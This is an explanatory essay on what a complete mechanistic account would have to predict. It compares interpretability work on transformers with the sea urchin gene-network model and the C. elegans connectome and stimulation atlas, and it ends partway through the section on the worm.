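# What a complete mechanistic account of a neural network would need to predict

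## What a mechanistic account is, and what it can be asked to predict

A mechanistic account explains what a system does by describing what each part does and how the organisation of the parts produces the behaviour of the whole. Biologists give such accounts for cells and nervous systems. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that tries to give them for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network, called weights, until its outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so researchers have to work them out from the trained network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

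Artificial networks should be easier to understand than cells in one respect, because researchers can read every weight and record every activation (the number each component outputs for a given input). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. But a full record of these numbers doesn't explain how a network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, wrote that they had a complete description of networks that classify images or play Go, but that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the processing worked. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the numbers are also of little help in predicting how a language model will respond to a new prompt.

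Predictive completeness is the degree to which an account predicts everything it is meant to cover, including the effects of interventions and the system's failures. Biology has two cases for comparison. One is a gene network model that computes where genes switch on in the sea urchin embryo. The other is the wiring diagram of a nematode's nervous system, which predicts the worm's signals poorly on its own.

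### How a transformer computes

Most large language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The network then keeps a running vector for each token position, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream.

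The layers alternate between two types, attention layers and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the basic action of a head is to move information from one token position to another. Write x_i for the vector at position i. The head first scores each pair of positions:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights A_ij that add up to one. In a language model, j can only be i itself or an earlier position. The head then adds to the stream at position i the weighted sum

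Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The four W matrices hold learned weights. W_Q and W_K determine where the head draws information from, and W_V and W_O determine what it passes on. Researchers can therefore study the two pairs separately, as the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit".

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (its neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a simple non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A program outside the network picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

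A transformer with no layers, just an embedding followed by an unembedding, can predict the next token only from the current one. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack".

### Features, circuits and interventions

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the parts of a network that are easiest to identify, such as single neurons and attention heads, often have no single clear role. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in a network's activations that stand for something, such as positive sentiment. The literature also uses "feature" for the thing represented, which Williams and colleagues consider a source of confusion. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers hypothesize carries out one task.

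A correlation between an activation and a property of the input cannot show that the network uses the activation to track that property, so researchers intervene on the network. One such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a fixed or average value. For example, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer, one head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. From the weights, the researchers concluded that the head gives far more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, and that the order of the four numbers hardly matters. When they set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, accuracy barely changed, at 99.93%,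 as their account implied.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network had on another input. Suppose a model completes one prompt with "Paris" and a similar one with "Rome". If copying one attention head's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that head carries information that affects the choice.

Neither method reveals a mechanism directly. Quanta Magazine reports cases of self-repair, in which other components take over the function of one that researchers have switched off, so an ablation with no visible effect does not necessarily mean that the component was idle. It also reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one place, even when they have strong evidence that the model stores that knowledge elsewhere.

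### Wiring and dynamics

Wiring is which parts connect to which. Dynamics is how the activity of the parts changes over time, given the wiring and an input. Two units are enough to show how far the second can vary while the first stays fixed. Let each unit receive the same steady input I and one connection from the other, and let their activities x and y follow

τ dx/dt = −x + f(I − w y − g a)

τ dy/dt = −y + f(I − w x − g b)

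Here f is an S-shaped response curve, τ is a unit's response time, and w is the connection strength, positive for inhibition and negative for excitation. The fatigue variables a and b each track their own unit's activity with a time constant T (T da/dt = −a + x, and likewise for b), and g is the strength of the fatigue effect. Suppose the input holds both units near the steepest part of f, where the slope is 1.

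| Connection | Fatigue | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation (w = −2) | none | Both end up high, or both low |
| Inhibition (w = 2) | none | One ends up high and the other low, depending on which began ahead |
| Inhibition (w = 2) | slow (g = 2, T longer than τ) | The two take turns |
| Inhibition (w = 2) | fast (g = 2, T shorter than τ) | Both settle at the same middle level |

The connection diagram, two units with an arrow each way, is the same in every row. The last two rows differ only in a time constant. Near the balanced state, a small lead by one unit grows at a rate of (w − 1)/τ, while fatigue counteracts it on the time scale T. With these values, the balanced state is unstable exactly when T exceeds τ.

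Real neurons behave this way. *Blue plaque review series*, a historical review of work on rhythm-generating circuits, recounts how Harmon and Reiss obtained rhythmic alternation from pairs of mutually inhibiting model neurons with steady drive and fatigue. *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches* reports that two pairs of mutually inhibiting neurons set the timing of the leech's heartbeat, and that slow electrical currents in the cells end each phase. Activity can switch from one cell to the other in two ways. In "release" the active cell weakens until it no longer inhibits the other, and in "escape" the inhibited cell recovers until it shuts off the active one. Which of the two occurs depends on the voltage at which a cell begins to inhibit its partner, and *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust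 to perturbation* reports that the two mechanisms differ in how well they withstand disturbance. So someone who knew the wiring and had recorded the rhythm could still wrongly predict the effect of a change in temperature.

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* lists the strength, sign and timescale of connections among the properties that anatomical maps omit or leave ambiguous. In an artificial network, the wiring consists of the architecture and the weights, so the sign and strength of every connection are known. In a transformer, the order of the layers takes the place of time. We can then calculate all of the network's activity on a given input, though this takes a great deal of arithmetic.

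### What philosophers of science require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that philosophers have broadly adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes timing (order, rate and duration) in this organisation, along with spatial and causal relations, so on this view a wiring diagram alone does not fully describe a mechanism.

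An account can predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, since forcing the needle down brings no rain. Similarly, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow is not the reason for the height. Many philosophers therefore want an explanation to support claims about what would happen if somebody changed one of the parts.

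The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five norms for explanations of how a system works inside. An explanation has to do more than redescribe the phenomenon; a model that maps inputs to outputs but omits the internal causes is only a "phenomenal" model. It should include the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones. It should describe how the mechanism actually works, since an account of how it might work is only a hypothesis. It should be intelligible to people with the right background. It should also be complete enough for what its users want from it. The philosophers Craver and Kaplan have proposed judging completeness against the mechanism itself, so that a fully complete description would cover all the relevant parts, properties, activities and organisation and nothing else, though they do not conclude that less complete descriptions are worthless.

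In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a fairly precise form to the demand that an account describe a neural network's actual workings. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the account and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the account's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. They hold that each network has one ideal explanation for an account to match. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Both sides accept that an account should correctly predict what happens inside the network as well as its output, so the disagreement matters less for testing.

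### Six kinds of prediction

One can test an account on six kinds of prediction. The largest-of-four network illustrates most of them.

1. Outputs on familiar inputs. The account of Gross and colleagues implies that the network will output the largest number, and it nearly always does.

2. Internal activity. Their measurements of the weights imply that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Anyone can check this against the recorded activations.

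3. Effects of interventions. The ablation of the position-dependent attention scores is a test of this kind. The account implied almost no change in accuracy, and almost none followed.

4. Outputs on new kinds of input. The small network cannot supply this test, because its 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are all of one kind. For a language model the test is severe. Quanta Magazine notes that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, so an account that is correct for one phrasing of a question may be wrong for the next.

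5. Failures, and their rate. Gross and colleagues found that the copying step is less dependable for numbers below about 7. All four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences, whereas the networks err on 0.08% on average, so most of the errors must have another source. The attention ratio suggests one. In the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50 the three smaller numbers together draw 47% of the attention, which leaves a thin margin for the right answer.

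6. Any of these at less cost than running the system.

### The exact copy, and the cost of a prediction

A second copy of the weights would pass the first five tests. It gives the same outputs and internal activity as the original, responds identically to every ablation, handles new inputs the same way, and can be run often enough to count its failures. But it explains nothing, because it is the object that needed explaining. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that a trace of the network's computation on a single input is a formal proof that the network gives the output it does, but is usually neither concise nor illuminating.

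The argument is weaker in biology. Biologists don't start with an exact copy of an embryo, so they have to build a working model from measurements. If the model then behaves like the animal, this is some evidence that they have identified the right parts. With an artificial network, researchers have a working model from the start, which is why the sixth kind of prediction matters so much. If an account yields answers with less compute than running the network takes, it must have captured some regularity in the computation.

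Gross and colleagues measured how much computation a mechanistic account saves in proving a lower bound on the accuracy of their small networks. Running a network on every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A second proof uses part of the mechanism. It treats the head's QK and OV circuits separately and uses the fact that order hardly matters, so it only has to cover sequences with at most three distinct numbers. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.31%. Proofs that rely more heavily on the account take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these guarantees only about 70%. The guarantee drops because the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the account leaves unexplained. In that worst case, small unexplained remainders in different components can compound, even when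 they do little harm in practice. The researchers identify this as a main obstacle to extending the method.

Whether a rare failure can be predicted at all depends on how much computation the prediction takes. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on deriving networks' behaviour from their structure, gives the example of a catastrophic output that occurs only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the rate by running the network would take around 10¹⁸ samples, and an exact copy of the network would need just as many. Someone who knows that the three conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. The multiplication is justified only by the independence, which is a fact about the mechanism. ARC's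 *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a related calculation on real but untrained networks. It estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them, and its estimates are more accurate than sampling.

A person may not be able to follow an account that predicts a network's behavior with little compute. Lillicrap and Kording regard compactness as necessary for understanding, at least so far. They point out that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact way to evaluate a position in Go. They expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because the world those networks have learned about is full of arbitrary detail. ARC accepts that an explanation may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. It looks for explanations written in a formal language, for an algorithm rather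 than a person to use in calculating the answer. Such an explanation could do well on all six kinds of prediction and still not meet the philosophers' norm of intelligibility.

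## The sea urchin embryo: a gene network model that computes where genes switch on

Every cell in an animal embryo carries the same genes, and cells become different because different genes are active in them. Much of the control comes from transcription factors, proteins that bind to short stretches of DNA near a gene and switch it on or off. Transcription factors are made from genes too, and other transcription factors control those genes. A gene regulatory network (GRN) consists of the genes that switch one another on and off and the rule by which each gene responds. If this network directs development, we should be able to use it to calculate, from the contents of the egg, which genes will be active in each part of the embryo, hour by hour.

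Eric Davidson's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) computed where genes switch on in the endomesoderm of the purple sea urchin, *Strongylocentrotus purpuratus*. This part of the embryo gives rise to the gut (endoderm) and to mesoderm, including the skeleton and pigment cells. The calculation covers the first 30 hours, up to gastrulation, when the gut begins to fold inward. By then the endomesoderm has four regions. The cells that will build the larva's skeleton, which descend from a few small cells called micromeres, are at the bottom of the embryo. A ring of other mesoderm, the source of the pigment cells, surrounds them. The anterior endoderm, which becomes the foregut and midgut, and the posterior endoderm, which becomes the hindgut, lie beyond the ring.

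### Finding the links and the rules

*Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins* (Martik, Lyons and McClay, 2016) describes how Davidson's group and other laboratories assembled the network. They found hundreds of genes for transcription factors and signalling proteins in the 2006 sea urchin genome sequence. They measured when each gene became active and stained whole embryos to see where. At first they set aside genes that were active everywhere, since these seemed unlikely to determine what a region becomes. Istrail and Peter, in *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?*, put the number of regulatory factors in the endomesoderm network at about 50.

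To find the links, researchers blocked one gene at a time. They injected eggs with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that stops a cell from making one particular protein, and measured how the activity of the other regulatory genes changed. If gene C switched off when they blocked gene A, then A activates C. But A might act through a third gene, so for many links they also examined the regulatory DNA, where transcription factors bind. They attached the stretch that controls C to a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to see, and put both into an egg. If mutating the site where A's protein should bind also switched off the reporter, the link was direct.

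The same experiments show how a gene combines its inputs. If blocking either factor A or factor B nearly silences gene C, the rule is C = A AND B. If two separate stretches of regulatory DNA can each switch the gene on, the rule includes an OR. If the gene switches on in the wrong region when a factor is missing, the rule includes a NOT.

Working out the rule for one gene can take years. The gene *endo16*, active in the midgut, has about 2,300 letters of regulatory DNA, with more than 30 binding sites for 13 transcription factors. Istrail and Peter describe how researchers divided this DNA into seven modules and tested them alone and in combination. The modules' effects are not simply additive. Module A multiplies the output of module B by four, and the modules that repress the gene outside the endoderm have no effect without module A. Istrail (2021), in *Davidson Causality*, writes the whole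 rule as a short program. If a repressor is active and one site in module A is occupied, the output is zero. Otherwise, if two other sites are occupied, the output is twice the sum of modules B and G. If they are not, the output follows a single factor, Otx. Three further sites double the result. The model of the whole network leaves out these quantities and keeps only the logic.

### A calculation that starts from the egg

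In 2012, Peter, Faure and Davidson, in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, turned the network into a working program. Every gene is either on (1) or off (0), and each has one rule. Davidson (2013), in *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development*, gives the general form:

A(t) = B(t − 3) AND C(t − 3) AND NOT D(t − 2)

Here t is the time in hours. Gene A is on if B and C were on three hours ago and the repressor D was off two hours ago.

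The three-hour delay is the time between one gene switching on and a gene it controls switching on. During that time, the cell copies the first gene into RNA, makes protein from the RNA, and builds up enough protein to act on the second gene. Bolouri and Davidson had calculated the delay nine years earlier, in *Transcriptional regulatory cascades in development*, from rates measured in sea urchin embryos, so nobody chose it to fit the expression patterns. The delay holds for embryos at 15 °C, and Peter and her colleagues used it for almost all the interactions.

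Bolouri and Davidson's calculation also gives some reason to treat genes as switches. A target gene comes on long before the factor that drives it reaches its final level, so the exact level should matter little. Gildor and Ben-Tabou de-Leon later found support for this in a Mediterranean sea urchin, where the time when a gene switches on varies less between individuals than its peak RNA level does. Switches are also more practical, according to the slides of KITP's 2011 talk *More on Developmental Gene Regulatory Networks*, because differential equations for a network of this size would have far too many parameters and suit the geometry of an embryo badly.

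Cells also signal to one another. A cell that makes the protein Delta activates a receptor, Notch, on the cells it touches, which respond through a factor called Su(H). In the program, Su(H) becomes active in a region one hour after a neighbouring region switches on *delta*. The signalling protein Wnt works through the factor Tcf, which activates genes if a neighbour is sending Wnt and represses them if not. These rules depend on which regions touch at each hour. The modellers supplied the cell lineages and geometry as inputs rather than having the program compute them.

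They also supplied the starting state. Certain transcription factors are already in the egg, and the program sets these to "on" for the first few hours. It then applies the same rules in every region at every hour, and regions diverge only because they started with different factors or have different neighbours. Unlike the worm's wiring diagram, the model specifies what each connection does and how long it takes.

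### One rule, hour by hour

The gene *gcm* is necessary for pigment cells. Istrail and Peter use it to show how a rule runs. Delta signalling switches *gcm* on. Gcm protein activates *gatae*, Gatae protein activates *six1/2*, and Gcm and Six1/2 together can keep *gcm* on without the signal. With N for the signal, and a delay of one hour to keep the example short, the rules are:

gcm(t) = N(t) OR [gcm(t − 1) AND six1/2(t − 1)]

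gatae(t) = gcm(t − 1)

six1/2(t) = gatae(t − 1)

The table shows a cell that receives the signal for four hours and another that receives it for one hour. Each entry gives the states of N, *gcm*, *gatae* and *six1/2*, in that order.

| Hour | Four-hour signal | One-hour signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
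| 5 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |

In the first cell, all three genes are on by hour 2. At hour 3, both halves of the rule for *gcm* are true because the signal is present and Gcm and Six1/2 were both on an hour before. When the signal stops at hour 4, the second half is enough to keep the genes on permanently. In the second cell, the signal ends too soon, and *gcm* is already off by the time *six1/2* comes on. The second half of the rule requires both, so it is not met, and all three genes are off after hour 2.

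Under these rules, a signal must continue for at least three hours to have a lasting effect. That minimum would be nine hours if each step took three hours, and twelve if each took four. Changing only the delay, and none of the links or rules, can therefore determine whether a group of cells keeps its identity.

### How well the computed pattern matched

Peter, Faure and Davidson compared the full model's output with gene activity in real embryos. *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a summary of the work on The Node, a site for developmental biologists, reports the comparison for 33 genes in four regions, or 132 combinations of gene and region. Davidson counts 130 of these as correct for the period from 18 to 30 hours.

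The Node names two genes as exceptions. The model turns *brn1/2/4* on in a region where the real gene is silent, and it keeps *wnt8* on too long. The summary attributes both errors to inputs that nobody has found yet. A missing repressor is the obvious candidate, since both errors are excess activity.

The finer, hourly comparison covers 2,772 combinations of gene, place and time. Davidson reports "very few significant discrepancies" among them but does not give a count. In *Brief Notes on the Meaning of a Genomic Control System* (2014), he wrote that the model predicted all the spatial and almost all the temporal gene activity observed in this phase.

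A match gene by gene and hour by hour is much harder to get by luck than a roughly correct pattern of tissues. *Regulatory logic and pattern formation in the early sea urchin embryo*, a separate modelling study, describes a search through all possible networks of two nodes, each of which could stand for a group of genes. One of these networks could produce three bands of tissue from two starting cell types. A model that only had to put mesoderm and endoderm in the right order could therefore succeed and still be wrong about nearly every gene.

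The best evidence that the match was not luck is that it collapsed when the modellers changed only the step, from three hours to four. In Davidson's words, the change "totally ruins" the computation. Timing errors accumulate along the chain of genes. A gene five steps from the start comes on at hour 15 with three-hour steps but at hour 20 with four-hour steps, and by then a signal or a partner it depends on may be gone. So the model needed the right delay as well as correct wiring and logic to produce the pattern, and the delay that worked was the one Bolouri and Davidson had calculated from the chemistry.

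### Three simulated experiments

Peter and her colleagues then disturbed the model in three ways and compared the results with experiments on embryos.

One simulation removed *delta* from the skeleton-forming cells. In real embryos, this stops the neighbouring cells from becoming mesoderm, and endoderm genes that should switch off there stay on. The model reproduced both effects. The Node reports that *gcm* and *gatae* disappeared from the future mesoderm, while the endoderm genes *blimp1b*, *foxa* and *hox11/13b* appeared in it. The model also predicted effects that nobody had yet tested, including the loss of a gene called *genex* and of Su(H) activity. The Su(H) prediction is a weak test, though, because the rule for Su(H) simply copies the state of *delta* in the neighbouring cells.

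Another simulation switched on the gene *pmar1* everywhere. Pmar1 normally acts only in the micromeres, where it represses HesC, which would otherwise repress the genes for the skeletal lineage. The simulation reproduced the result of experiments in which an embryo with Pmar1 in all its cells turns entirely into mesenchyme, the loose type of cell that normally builds the skeleton.

The third experiment dates from 1935, when Sven Hörstadius transplanted micromeres to the top of a sea urchin embryo, far from their normal place, and the embryo grew a second gut there. Ransick and Davidson repeated the experiment in 1993 with molecular markers and found a complete, properly arranged endomesoderm at the top. To simulate this, the modellers gave the cells at the top the maternal factors of micromeres. Three rings then formed around these cells, one with the gene activity of mesoderm and one for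 each of the two types of endoderm.

All three outcomes were known beforehand, so none of them is a prediction in the ordinary sense. The *delta* result is the weakest evidence, because researchers had learned from earlier experiments that *gcm* needs the Delta signal and had written this into the rule for *gcm*. The transplant is more convincing because the rules had to work together in a part of the embryo that normally makes neither gut nor skeleton, and had to produce several tissues in the right arrangement when only the starting state was changed.

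Three is also a small number. The model of fruit fly mesoderm formation in *Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Can Formally Explain Mesoderm Specification* reproduces the main markers of each tissue in more than twenty mutants.

The time limit also matters here, because a model that stops at 30 hours misses any later recovery. The 2011 slides show that when Davidson's group blocked Pmar1, the embryos had no skeleton-forming cells in the expected place at 30 hours but had recovered by 72 hours. When the group also blocked the factor Blimp, the embryos did not recover. An embryo can thus compensate for a loss by a second route, as language models sometimes do after an ablation.

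### When is a gene network complete?

The output of a gene regulatory network (GRN) is the regulatory state, the set of transcription factors active in a given cell. Davidson proposed that a GRN model is complete to the degree that it correctly predicts how regulatory states change in time and space. This test is strict because it applies to the system as a whole. In Istrail's account of Davidson's principles, no number of partial explanations adds up to a complete one, and only deliberate perturbation can reveal a mechanism.

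Istrail (2019), in *Eric Davidson's Regulatory Genome for Computer Science*, adds that the model must contain all the genes and all the links between them, and that an experiment must show each link to be direct and causal. He treats meeting these requirements as equivalent to predicting exactly, so exact prediction would prove that the causal account is complete. Davidson concluded that for on-or-off gene activity in the early embryo there is "not much room" for other levels of explanation, such as chemical marks on the DNA packaging or small regulatory RNAs, though he allowed that these might matter more later.

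The model's success does support this. If some unknown process had a large influence on which genes are active, a program without it should have made many more mistakes. But exact prediction cannot prove that the causal account is complete, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern (degeneracy). For example, Martik and colleagues describe a sea urchin, *Eucidaris*, whose lineage separated from that of the purple sea urchin more than 255 million years ago. It appears to lack the double repression by Pmar1 and HesC, yet its larva has a similar skeleton. Someone who saw only the finished skeleton could not tell which of the two networks had made it.

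The test is also partly circular. The modellers wrote the rules from knockdowns and expression data on the same genes in the same embryos whose expression patterns they then tried to reproduce, so they knew the right answers while they worked. The result is still informative, because each rule describes only one gene's response to its inputs, and the program computes those inputs too, so an early error would spread. But a match with known patterns is weaker evidence than a match with experiments that nobody has yet done.

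### What "on" and "off" leave out

The model cannot predict how active a gene is, so for *endo16* it would miss both the fourfold amplification and the doubling. In *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* (2023), Deichmann reports that the biologist James Briscoe admires the sea urchin work but thinks its emphasis on connections underplays quantities and dynamics, which become crucial where there is feedback. According to Briscoe, Davidson was increasingly interested in quantitative data in his last years.

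Switches with a fixed delay may also suit sea urchins better than other animals. Deichmann contrasts the sea urchin's fast, regular cascade with the development of mammalian T cells, a type of white blood cell. T cells develop slowly, with highly variable timing, and chance plays a large part in what a cell becomes. The Runx transcription factors bind about 10,000 of roughly a million possible sites in early T cells but a different 10,000 in other blood cells, so a rule that names only the factor would miss the difference between cell types.

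The model also does not predict the shape of the body. It computes that a cell has the gene activity of gut, but not that a sheet of cells will bend into a tube, which depends on how cells move, stick together and push on their neighbours. The network helps control these movements. Martik and colleagues report that when cells leave the embryo's outer layer to become mobile, five separate parts of the network control five aspects of the change, such as the cells' shape and their loss of adhesion. But the 2012 program does not include the mechanics needed to compute the movements.

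The model also does not cover the ectoderm, the future skin and nervous system. According to a Caltech press release, the group aimed to model the whole embryo, which Davidson called a matter of time, effort and resources. *Developmental gene regulatory network connections predicted by machine learning* later counted 55 genes in the endomesoderm network and 39 in a separate network for the ectoderm.

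Some later work has checked individual rules. Cui (2016), in *Refining Sea Urchin Developmental Gene Regulatory Network Models by Incorporating Wnt Signaling*, examined the regulatory DNA of *hox11/13b*, one of the model's endoderm genes, in embryos up to 60 hours old. Cui identified three direct regulators, Ets, Eve and Tcf, which together account for the gene's early activity. Its late activity in the hindgut requires two modules of regulatory DNA together, whereas in *gcm* two modules work independently, as an OR. Even when a gene is known to have two modules, finding out how they combine takes an experiment. Cui's work tests and extends the network's entry for one gene, but it doesn't show how well the whole 2012 program would predict the effects of perturbations its makers had not seen.

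### Predictions made before the experiment

A later model, of the sea squirt *Ciona*, comes closer to such a test. *Ciona* is a simple marine relative of the vertebrates, and its early embryo has so few cells that researchers can name each one. *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos* (Tokuoka and Satou, 2023) models the 13 regulatory genes that first become active at the 32-cell stage. Each gene has a logical rule, as in the sea urchin model.

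The rules draw on 18 upstream factors, which can be present or absent in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, far too many to test. The researchers therefore chose the simplest rule that fitted all the experimental results so far. If several rules were equally simple, they did more experiments until one was left. They then tested the chosen rule under new conditions.

This procedure exposed an error in an earlier version of the rule for the gene *Nodal*. The rule predicted that certain treatments would switch *Nodal* on at the 16-cell stage, one cell division early, but they didn't do so in real embryos. Tokuoka and Satou reasoned that some activator was missing at the 16-cell stage but present at the 32-cell stage, and found one, a protein called Zfpm. With Zfpm added to the rule, the predictions for the 16-cell stage were correct.

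The researchers next used the model to design an experiment. In one pair of cells in the 32-cell embryo, only *Nodal* and *Otx* are active out of the 13 genes, and the researchers looked for a way to produce this pattern at the 16-cell stage. The model indicated that Sox1/2/3 and a growth factor of the FGF family would produce it if they acted in all cells. The researchers injected the RNA for Sox1/2/3 and added FGF to the sea water. *Nodal* and *Otx* came on in the upper half of the embryo, as the model had predicted, and the other 11 genes did not. None of the sea urchin model's published perturbations is quite like this experiment. But the *Ciona* model's task is easier, because it covers a single step and takes the distribution of the upstream factors from observation, whereas the sea urchin model computes 30 hours of activity from the egg onwards.

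Tokuoka and Satou also tested how much of each rule the pattern depends on by removing one regulator at a time from the AND clauses. In 55 of the 100 removals, the computed pattern stayed the same. They confirmed this in embryos for *Nodal*. The gene needs Zfpm when its regulatory DNA is normal, but a version with altered DNA gave the same pattern without Zfpm. These results bear on Istrail's equation of prediction with causal completeness, because in more than half the cases a rule missing a real regulator would have passed any test done only on normal embryos. To find such gaps, researchers have to put embryos into states that do not normally occur, as in the failed *Nodal* experiment.

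## The nematode: a full wiring diagram and a measured map of signals

The experiments that revealed the links in the sea urchin network also showed what each link does. In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, biologists had mapped most of the nervous system's connections by 1986, long before anyone could measure the signals that travel along them. The worm therefore shows how much a wiring diagram can predict on its own and how much measurements of the signals add.

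### What the connectome contains and omits

An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. Each has a name, and biologists can find the same one in every animal. To map the connections, researchers cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each cell from one slice to the next. The resulting map, or connectome, shows two kinds of connection. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter that acts on another. At a gap junction, a channel lets electric current pass directly between two cells.

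The 1986 map had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 refinement of the map, notes that researchers had earlier tried to complete it by assuming, without good reason, that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of others. Researchers have since mapped more individuals. More than 75% of the connections are common across animals, according to *Neural Interactome*, a paper on simulating the worm's neurons, so no single map fits every worm exactly.

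A connectome does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so modellers often infer this from the transmitter. *Neural Interactome*, for example, treats neurons that release GABA as inhibitory and those that release glutamate or acetylcholine as excitatory. But the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors. The neuron SAADL releases acetylcholine, yet *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that stimulating it inhibits the neuron OLLR, probably because OLL neurons have a chloride channel that acetylcholine opens. Other neurons send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner.

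The worm's connectome also lacks information about strength and timing. The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the fruit fly, whose connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other but not the size of the effects. A single time constant determined whether the pair of mutually inhibiting units described earlier alternated or settled down, and the worm's connectome contains no time constants.

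Neurons also communicate without synapses by releasing molecules such as neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids), which drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, a news article in The Transmitter, mentions a 2023 map of these possible "wireless" links. On average, neurons had more of these possible links than synaptic ones.

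### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The measurement of SAADL and OLLR comes from a much larger experiment that Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton University published in 2023. They bred worms with a light-sensitive protein system in each neuron, so that a focused laser pulse of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds could activate a single cell. Each neuron also contained a combination of coloured labels that identified it and an indicator that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does when the neuron is active.

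The researchers held each worm still, but awake, for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and recorded the rest. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, counting each direction separately, which is 66% of all possible pairs.

They called a pair functionally connected if the second neuron responded to stimulation of the first more consistently than chance would likely explain. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met this standard. The other 94% are not all silent. A separate test identified pairs that reliably failed to respond, and Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, an earlier version of the study, that most pairs passed neither test. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because inhibition shows up only in a neuron that is already active.

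A functional connection can run through several neurons. The shortest route through the connectome between two functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps, and functional connections became rarer as the route got longer. So the signals are somewhat related to the wiring, but a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably failed to respond.

The same stimulation did not always produce a response, and for some pairs of neurons the sign of the response changed. Randi and colleagues attribute this variation to the worm's internal state, its recent history and differences between individuals. The worms also crawled more slowly than wild worms, at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15, so their signals may differ from those of a healthy animal.

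### Predicting the signals from the wiring

Synapse counts describe only direct connections, whereas a measured response reflects every route between two neurons. To compare the two fairly, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and calculated how the others responded.

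The simulation got some things right. Pairs for which it predicted a large response did tend to have larger measured responses. Overall, though, the agreement was poor, and some pairs that should hardly have responded at all responded strongly. The researchers summarised the fit across all pairs with R², which compares the errors of a prediction with the errors one would make by guessing the average every time:

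R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

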